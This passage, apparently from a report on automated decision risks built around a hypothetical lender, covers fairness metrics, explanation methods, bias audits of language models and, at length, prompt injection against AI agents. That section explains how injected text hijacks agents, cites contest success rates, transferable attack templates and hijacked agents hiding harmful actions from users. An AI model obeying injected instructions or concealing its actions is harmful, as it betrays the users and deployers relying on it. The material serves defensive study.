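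The figures for that decision are hard to get. FPR and PPV depend on what refused applicants would have done, so Larkfield can estimate them only if it approves a random sample of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. Recorded outcomes can also be biased. Chouldechova warns that COMPAS studies measure recorded reoffending, and US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often, comparing error rates may be misleading.

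### How a disparity appears after release

A model can meet the chosen standard in testing and fail it later, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a model for screening welfare applications.

One cause of unequal outcomes is a change in who applies for loans. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study label shift in which default rates change more in one group than in another. Within each group, defaulters and repayers look the same as before, so the model still approves the same share of defaulters (the false negative rate, FNR) and refuses the same share of repayers (the false positive rate, FPR). But the share of the whole group that it refuses is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, which depends on the group's default rate, p.

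Suppose 10% of each group would default, and the model refuses 60% of defaulters and 10% of repayers in both groups. It then refuses 15% of each group. If layoffs double the default rate in one group, the model refuses 20% of that group, and the share of its refusals that are correct rises from 40% to 60%. The lender now has a disparity if it committed to equal selection rates, but not if it committed to equal error rates. Real changes usually affect error rates too. For example, error rates diverge if self-employed applicants, for whom Larkfield's model is less accurate, become more common in only one group.

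Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, used records of 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals to study how models' accuracy changed over time for different groups of patients. They trained the models on 2013 data to predict complications and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but faster for Black patients. Updating the model on the whole population helped both groups but did not close the gap.

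The same model's calibration gap between men and women had narrowed, but only because its predictions for men had got worse. Updating the model repaired those predictions and widened the gap again, so a narrowing gap doesn't always mean a model has improved. The researchers describe the work as exploratory and didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of the individual trends may be due to chance.

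Sometimes the disparity existed from the start, but the group was too small for the test to reveal it. If the test data include 20 reliable borrowers from a small group and the model refuses three of them, the measured refusal rate is 15%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. An experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted the same gap in groups of different sizes. The tested method confirmed the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and about 95% when it had 120. In *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of clinical risk models, 12 of 15 comparisons had too little data to establish a gap of the size observed. A finding of "no significant disparity" can therefore mean that the test was too weak. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such groups as unresolved and examining other evidence, such as which features the model uses.

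Staff can also create a disparity that testing the model would not reveal. If Larkfield's officers approve 60% of borderline applicants from one group and 40% of those with the same scores from another, outcomes differ even though the scores are equally accurate for both groups. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study of a Kentucky bail reform that set default recommendations based on risk scores. The study found that judges overrode these recommendations to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

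AI tools can also reduce unequal treatment. In a field experiment on child protection, *Better Together?* (2025), giving staff a risk tool seems to have reduced the extra scrutiny that Black children received compared with other children at the same risk. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of the effect is uncertain. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a survey of 21 articles that found little evidence of disparate impact by race but also few high-quality studies.

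### Three kinds of explanation

These measures all describe groups, but an applicant who is refused a loan wants to know the reason for that one decision. A lender can look for it in several ways.

An interpretable model, such as a scorecard that adds points for each risk factor, is simple enough for a trained person to follow directly. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives logistic regression as an example and notes that even this takes some expertise to read.

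A feature attribution divides one result among the inputs, for instance by assigning 40% of a refusal to card debt. Many attributions use Shapley values. One version starts with a reference applicant, switches the features one by one to the real applicant's values, and averages each feature's effect over every possible order.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed a decision, for example "your application would have been approved if your income had been £5,000 higher". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed using these explanations for automated decisions because they don't require disclosing a model's internal logic.

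These methods can give different answers about the same refusal. If an applicant has a recent bankruptcy and an income just below what the model requires, an attribution may rank the bankruptcy first while a counterfactual mentions only the income. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) adds that features don't always correspond to separate actions. Someone who changes jobs to earn more also resets their length of employment, which may lead to another refusal. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, reports that counterfactuals from one model often fail on another, so an applicant who follows Larkfield's advice may still be refused if Larkfield has since retrained the model.

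Attributions can also understate how much correcting one factor would change a score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short credit history and heavy card use together add 4 to a risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting the card-use entry alone would remove the full 4. If that entry were a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

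Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone also fails in some cases. When two problems are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to matter.

The choice of reference applicant also affects the explanation. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports that the leading factor can change with the credit profiles used for comparison. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval line, because applicants want to know where they fell short of it. Chance can also affect the explanation, because common software estimates Shapley values by random sampling. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a loan refusal for which two runs of the same procedure, on the same model and applicant, produced lists of the top three reasons with none in common.

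### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose Larkfield avoids these estimation problems by using a simple scorecard. It has two candidates, and both refuse anyone with 5 points or more:

| Risk factor | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 4 | 1 |
| High card debt | 1 | 4 |
| Low income | 2 | 2 |

An applicant with all three problems scores 7 on either model and is refused. The main reason is credit history under Model 1 and card debt under Model 2. In Larkfield's old loans, nearly everyone with a short history also had high card debt, and the models score those people identically. The models make different decisions only about low-income applicants who have one of these two problems but not the other. If both kinds of applicant were equally rare in the old loans and defaulted equally often, the models are equally accurate, and Larkfield can't use those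 loans to choose between them. The choice still matters a lot to the applicant with all three problems, because paying off the card lowers the score to 6 under Model 1, which is still a refusal, and to 3 under Model 2, which is an approval.

Researchers call a group of about equally good models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Ganesh and colleagues explain that the choice among these models can depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that starts a computer's sequence of random choices.

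Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained five models on each of 24 datasets and compared their attributions for cases where all five made the same prediction. At least one of the top three features differed in 76.8% of comparisons, and in 8.0% the models shared none. One different feature out of three is a lenient test for disagreement, and the linear model, which adds up weighted factors, was about three percentage points less accurate than the others. Still, the results suggest that the problem in Larkfield's scorecards isn't limited to contrived cases.

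Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of model, partly because retraining one type with new random seeds left its explanations unchanged. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the seed probably had no effect under the default settings. In an experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that did add randomness to training, the order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable across 50 models trained on the same data.

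### When a faithful reason does not justify a decision

An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model produced its result. Suppose Larkfield refuses someone because of "too many recent credit enquiries", and the model did rely on that number. The explanation is faithful, but the refusal is unjustified if the enquiry that made the count too high came from another lender's marketing check.

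Górski compares explaining a score-based decision to explaining a court ruling. A judge is expected to give the facts, the rules and an argument that connects them, not to describe the brain activity behind the ruling. On this view, a bank that relies on a score owes its customer the same kind of explanation, and a list of weights is not enough. The argument is based on legal analysis and experience with building such systems, not on tests with refused borrowers.

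A justification can also go wrong if it doesn't reflect what the model relied on. Shanklin and colleagues note that US lenders must state their principal reasons partly to discourage discrimination, and that an unfaithful explanation would let a lender give a harmless reason for a refusal based on a protected characteristic. Larkfield's officer therefore needs to know which factors the model used, and somebody at Larkfield must be able to defend using them.

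That defence must also cover the choice of model. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found a model for the COMPAS data that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. According to *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), a bank may struggle to justify using a model that refused a loan if an equally accurate one would have approved it.

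## Prompt exploitation in experiments and on the open web

Data drift and group disparities can develop without anyone intending them, but prompt exploitation requires someone to write text meant to change what a system does. How often it happens therefore depends on what attackers want as well as on the model. An experiment can measure how often an attack works once somebody tries it, but not how many people will try.

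### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. It estimates how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far, then adds one and repeats. When a customer asks Larkfield's assistant to check a bank statement, the vendor's software joins the vendor's instructions, the customer's question and the contents of the statement into one sequence, which the model continues. The software usually puts markers between the parts, and providers train their models to give the deployer's instructions priority. But the markers are tokens too, and training only changes which continuations are likely, so a sentence in the bank statement can still work as an instruction.

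SQL injection, an older problem with databases, looks much the same. Many websites build commands in SQL, a language for querying databases, from what visitors type into a form. If the software pastes the visitor's text directly into the command, a visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will run it. A parameterised query reliably prevents this. The software sends the command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately, and the database engine treats that text as a value, never as a command.

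In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of this fix. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token. Developers can label documents as data, train models to favour real instructions or scan for attacks. He thinks these measures all try to add a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology doesn't make, so prompt injection may never be mostly eliminated in the way SQL injection has been.

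David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its own on their behalf. Larkfield's assistant can open account records that a customer can't, so a customer who controls the assistant gains that access. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose authority each request carries, but a language model can't reliably tell whose request it is handling. David C concludes that deployers should expect the attack to succeed sometimes and limit the damage, and that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

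This argument explains why nobody can promise that attacks on present models will never succeed. But a model that fails once in ten attempts and one that fails once in ten thousand are both "confusable", and the difference matters a great deal to a deployer.

### Who attacks whom

In direct injection, the attacker is the user, and the deployer can log the attack. Indirect injection comes from someone else, who needs no account with the deployer. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides an instruction in a CV for the recruiter's model to approve the application. The victim is then the recruiter using the model, who may not notice the attack.

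A customer can also get a bad answer from a chatbot without injecting anything. Suppose a borrower describes a hard year to Larkfield's assistant and asks whether the bank would surely waive a late fee, and the assistant wrongly says yes. The borrower hasn't posed as Larkfield or told the assistant to drop its rules, and the assistant might have made the same mistake with a customer who had no wish to push it. The boundary with direct injection is blurred because both kinds of text arrive in the same window and the model processes them in the same way, but the two problems need different fixes. Checking the assistant's promises against the fee rules catches the mistaken waiver whatever the customer intended, while a hidden instruction to open another customer's file calls for access controls.

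### The 2025 competition

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, for prizes worth $171,800. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces with simulated tools. In one workplace, a participant got an AI medical assistant to open and disclose another patient's records.

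More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3.4%, and every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. The organisers' main success rates, 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones, are higher because they are calculated per session, not per attempt. The gap was widest when the goal was a forbidden action, where the rates were 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. The two types of attack are not strictly comparable, because participants chose where to spend their effort and one category of goal had no indirect version. Even so, the fivefold overall difference gives deployers good reason to worry more about attacks hidden in the documents an agent reads than about those typed into the chat window.

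Larger or more capable models were not reliably safer. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and clearly better on tests of ability, but not proportionally harder to attack. Some attacks worked in many scenarios with only small changes. One template, tried in a single message, succeeded in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and a third on Llama 3.3.

To study repeated tries, the organisers picked 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one try per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20 to 60% of scenarios. With ten tries, most models broke them in close to 100%. These attacks had all worked before on some model, so the figures apply to someone who copies known attacks, as many real attackers do, rather than to a beginner inventing new ones.

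If every try had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k tries would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a different Gray Swan test, in which strong attacks on Anthropic's model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The formula, which assumes that tries are independent, predicts 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred. The tries are therefore not independent, presumably because some tasks are easy to hijack and others resist nearly every attack. Persistence helps attackers less than the formula predicts, but it still gives them a better than even chance of success within a hundred tries.

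### The 2026 competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second Gray Swan contest. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. A user who sees such a sign can step in. In one scenario, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email in the inbox gets the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user sees an ordinary list of emails and misses the deadline.

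The contest covered agents that call business tools, write code or operate a screen with mouse and keyboard. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3.2%) succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. General ability was again a poor predictor of resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had almost the same score on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think the provider's training methods matter more.

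They call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn, because the contest gave attackers advantages they rarely have in practice. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and immediately saw how the agent responded. A stranger who emails a company's assistant doesn't know what the user has asked or which tools the assistant has.

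An average over all attempts includes clumsy ones and early drafts, so a skilled attacker would do better. The contest also excluded attacks that build up over several turns. The headline rates leave out harmful actions that the agent disclosed in its reply, although mentioning a bank transfer afterwards does little to undo it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and only about half of those also met the conditions on the reply.

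Attacks that worked on the hardest targets were also the most likely to work on other models. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks, the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those found on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of near-identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Deployers therefore can't assume that an attacker will need to develop new attacks for their product. However, newer models can be much more resistant than their predecessors. The same collection of attacks succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro.

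### Injections on the open web

Because competitions pay people to attack, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked at what people do unpaid. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They compiled 3,963 phrases typical of injections and searched every page for them. They then checked the 27,860 matches in a partly manual process, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

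Fewer than half of the matches were real injections, leaving 12,075 on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Injections appeared on about eight pages in every million and one host in 87,000. The researchers also searched two indexes of internet-connected machines, Censys and Shodan, which brought the collection to 15,387 injections. Because they searched these indexes specifically for injections, the added examples can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

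Most of the injections had aims that a security team would not expect, and one injection could have several. Nearly 8,900 tried to disrupt whatever AI was reading the page, typically by making it produce nonsense. About 4,100 told the AI not to reuse personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were traps to detect bots. Some 1,500 sought better publicity, such as a favourable review or a citation, and 48 of these promoted a job candidate. Only 13 tried to extract confidential information. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed four out of five injections on their own sites. Much of this is a dispute between website owners and the companies that scrape their pages, and the two sides would disagree about whether an owner who tells a scraper to go away is an attacker.

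About 87% of the injections were invisible to human visitors, and just 54 templates accounted for 95% of all the injections collected. Injections also tend to persist, as 66% of the pages for which the researchers could find a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then.

To test whether the injections work, Khodayari and colleagues took 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them, giving each model the page in four formats. The model followed the injected instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when software had stripped the page down to plain text, and for small models it was 8% in that format. With the page's code left in, it was 1.1%, probably because the code shows that the text was hidden from human readers. The lowest rate, 0.2%, was for the complete server response, but it is misleadingly low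 because a quarter of those runs ended in an error when the input was too long for the model.

Recognising an attack didn't always prevent it either. In six runs the model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

These counts are a lower bound because a search for known phrases misses instructions in unusual wording, in other languages or inside images. It also misses pages behind a login and sites that show the injection only to AI visitors. The snapshot is also more than a year old, and Khodayari and colleagues cite a Google analysis that found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

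### Why laboratory rates and field counts differ

A contest measures how often an attack works once someone has made it, and a crawl measures how often an attack is there at all. The number a deployer wants depends on both:

successful attacks = items read × share that contain an attack × success rate

The figures from the web study imply that an agent summarising random public web pages would follow an injected instruction about once in eight million pages (1 ÷ (0.000008 × 0.016)), and the usual result would be a spoiled summary. This is a very rough estimate, since the tested injections were not weighted by how common they are. But such a low rate explains how a model can fail every scenario in a contest and still summarise web pages for months without trouble.

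The calculation changes when the attacker picks the target. Larkfield's assistant reads bank statements that customers upload. A fraudster can upload one with a hidden instruction, making 100% of their own documents attacks, and can try again the next day. A crawl of public pages would not record this attack, or attacks through email, shared files and private code, which are the channels that the contests simulated.

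The attackers' effort also differs. A contestant revises an attack until it works on a known task, while a website owner writes one fixed text for any AI that reads the page. The studies also define success differently. The 2026 contest required a harmful action, usually a concealed one, whereas the web study counted any summary that followed the injected text, including one that merely switched to German. The 3.2% from the contest and the 1.6% from the web study should therefore not be compared. Neither figure measures how often real attackers succeed against real deployments, which would require the deployers' own logs.

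Both approaches also miss slow attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes documents that plant a false entry in an agent's long-term memory, which affects an unrelated task weeks later. None of the benchmarks in this survey of 116 papers tests for attacks that carry over between sessions.

### Rates for newer models

The models in these studies are no longer the latest. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its contests, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. They give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a number of tries:

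| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 tries, and most were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the tests, but the comparison comes from a company whose own model does well in it, and conditions were not identical. A safety filter passed some requests from Fable 5.1 to an older Claude model, and the other companies' products may or may not have had extra protection. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it operated a screen, with a rate of 4.1% after 15 tries.

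A fixed set of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic also reports a test with an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios, using earlier Claude models as targets. Against Fable 5.1 without special filters, 9.26% of the attacker's attempts succeeded, and with 200 attempts per scenario it succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40. The same model's attack success rate for coding on the fixed benchmark was 0.3% after 15 tries. Anthropic notes that real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact task or make 200 attempts unnoticed. That is fair, but the gap is so wide that a success rate means little without a description of the attacker.

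Changing the test also changes the results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark, and zero in 129 browser scenarios. In the September results, the same model's rate is 4.8%, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report. The new attacks are the most likely reason for the increase, though the handover to older models may also have contributed.

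In OpenAI's figures, as in the 2025 contest, indirect attacks succeeded more often than direct ones. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), direct attacks by an automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol and about 3% against its two sister models. OpenAI used its own tests, so these numbers can't be used to rank its models against Anthropic's. In November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed the safety report for the successor to Fable 5.1.

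Even rates this low leave deployers at risk. Anthropic notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes. At an average success rate of 0.1% per try, the attacker would expect one success. But that average combines many attacks that nearly always fail with a few that often work, and an attacker who has found one of those few may get into a large share of the inboxes on the same day.

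### What each defence can guarantee

Providers train models to ignore instructions in documents. This training has probably reduced the rates more than anything else, and it costs the deployer nothing. But as David C explains, training only changes the probability that a model will follow such instructions, so it can't guarantee that the model will ignore them. Resistance also doesn't improve steadily from one model to the next. In the same coding test, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 0.3% against Claude Sonnet 5, which is from the same company. A deployer who switches models for better performance should test again for injection.

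Filters are separate programs that check what the model reads for attacks, or what it is about to do for dangerous steps. In the same coding test, Anthropic's filters cut the success rate of attempts against Fable 5.1 from 9.26% to 2.05%, and the number of breached scenarios from 31 to 18. Filters vary a lot in quality. In Anthropic's earlier tests of a browser agent on Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with the old ones and 1.4% with improved ones. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase. Combining filters helps less if they miss the same attacks. If an input filter and an action filter each miss a tenth of attacks, only 1% will get past both provided their mistakes are unrelated, but an attack disguised as ordinary work might well get past both. According to Dziemian and colleagues, attackers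 who adapt to a defence can easily defeat even defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

Limited permissions work differently, because ordinary software enforces them regardless of what the model outputs. David C relays a rule from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Suppose the vendor's software takes the account number from the customer's login and fetches only that customer's records. Even if a hidden instruction in a bank statement completely confuses the assistant, the assistant can't leak another customer's personal data, because it has no way to request that data. This guarantee holds as long as the software has no bugs. Some companies are building more elaborate versions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions FIDES, a Microsoft system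 that controls how information may flow through an agent.

The guarantee covers only what the software forbids, so Larkfield's assistant could still misstate the customer's own interest rate. Tight permissions also make an agent less useful, which is the main reason deployers resist them. An assistant that reads email from strangers but isn't allowed to send any is safe from one kind of theft, but many people wanted it to answer their email. The limits are still worth having when there is no attacker, for instance when an agent tries to delete data by mistake.

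Deployers can also limit how many times an attacker can try. Attackers usually need several attempts, and David C advises logging failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. If Larkfield suspended an account after ten suspicious requests, an attacker facing something like the Opus 4.5 test would have about a one in three chance of success instead of nearly two in three. This does little against an attacker who practises elsewhere until they have an attack that works the first time.

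Human confirmation means that a person must approve an action before the system carries it out. Software can block every payment until someone clicks to approve it, but that person may not understand what they are approving, and automation bias makes a quick yes more likely. A hijacked agent may also describe its action misleadingly, as the 2026 contest showed, and Dziemian and colleagues consider the full logs too long and complex for users to check. The approval screen should therefore take the recipient and amount directly from the pending payment, not from the agent's description. If Larkfield's staff approve fee waivers based on the assistant's summary, a customer who has fooled the assistant has a good chance of fooling them too.

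## Experiments on automated decisions and their human reviewers

Even without an attacker, a model may treat two equally good applicants differently, and the employee who should catch the mistake may approve it. Researchers can study both problems in experiments, where they control the information that the model and the employee receive.

### Matched-pair audits

In a matched-pair audit, researchers submit applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually the applicant's name, and compare the decisions. Because nothing else differs, any consistent difference in the decisions must come from that sign. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that fictitious applicants with typically white names received about 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. Language models are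 easier to audit because a model can judge both versions of a résumé in separate requests, while an employer who received both would become suspicious.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, had 14 models play a hiring manager and answer yes or no to candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level jobs. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in name. Only pairs that received two different answers reveal a bias. GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs, favoring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. White names therefore had an advantage of 2.12 percentage points (510 of 24,024 pairs).

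Nine of the 13 newer models significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results would not remain significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. Results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most newer models favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in how companies train models after 2023 explain the reversal. That is plausible, but the audit can't establish it, and only one of the models dates from 2023.

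Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on job applications, loan applications and emergency patients. In 40,726 requests, the models rated a case, made a yes-or-no decision or ranked four cases. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference. The models shortlisted about 56% of job applicants, and the rates for Black and white names differed by only 0.2 percentage points. When the researchers planted artificial disparities to test the method, it reliably detected the larger ones but not the smallest, so small biases may remain, especially in rankings of loan applicants and patients.

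When four candidates were identical except for their names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they identified it as a fairness test in 89% of cases. They also gave equal ranks to candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models had a hidden preference. Still, an employer learns almost nothing from such an obvious test. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised other comparisons by varying the candidates' qualifications. In these, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places, an effect at least comparable to any demographic one they measured. An employer can remove that advantage by shuffling the list.

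An audit's result also depends on which decision it tests. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0 to 2.8%. But the versions also described men and women differently, for example calling men "decisive" and women "empathetic". In a smaller test where only the name, title and pronouns differed, these raised men's estimates in only half of the eight comparisons. Where they had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, which matters because real applicants may describe themselves in such terms.

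Audits of general-purpose models also don't cover the specialised tools that many employers buy. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports racial disparities in one vendor's tool across 4 million applications, and applicants are suing another vendor, Workday, over alleged discrimination.

### Reviewers who receive biased advice

The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington tested this safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people recruited online. Participants had four minutes to read five résumés for a job and choose three people to interview. Two white men and two non-white men were about equally qualified, and the fifth candidate was clearly unsuitable. Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with recommendations that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made these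 recommendations neutral, moderately biased or completely biased towards one group.

In the 1,526 usable trials, participants' choices closely followed the advice. For high-status jobs, the estimated chance that they chose both white candidates was:

| AI recommendations | Chose both white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% |
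| Completely biased towards white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 25% |
| Completely biased towards non-white candidates | 9% |

Even participants who rated the advice as poor were far less likely to favour white candidates when the AI recommended only non-white ones. However, the four suitable candidates were equally good, so none of these choices was a mistake, and following a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie. The experiment shows that people pass on a machine's bias when they have no strong reason to choose otherwise, but not that they would accept a clearly worse candidate. Near-ties are the cases that matter for a lender like Larkfield, because it sends only borderline cases to its loan officers.

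*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited them in 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

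Of the professionals, 460 decided alone. Another 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The remaining 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither gender nor nationality. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Professionals working without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women, but the bias by nationality remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians, despite the warning. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

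They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Yet this weak influence was enough to reverse the direction of gender discrimination. A company's decisions could therefore reflect the AI's bias even if its staff often overruled the AI.

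### Experts who receive wrong advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, as when a loan officer approves a mistaken refusal. In an error of omission, they miss a problem, such as a forged payslip, because the machine didn't flag it.

Errors of commission are easy to provoke in an experiment, even among specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. It fell less among very experienced radiologists, from 82.3%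 to 45.5%.

Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study in which wrong advice lowered the accuracy of 223 healthcare professionals significantly below their baseline.

### Whether explanations help

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing a machine's reasons helps reviewers notice when those reasons are bad. They recruited 320 people online to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned above a certain income. Some saw only GPT-4o's prediction, and others also saw a written explanation. People who saw a neutrally worded explanation followed the prediction more often, but they were no more accurate. An exploratory analysis suggested that this was because explanations raised reliance on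 wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for an AI that combines different kinds of input. Explanations raised the share of correct advice people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People corrected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In a 2021 study summarised in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, right or wrong.

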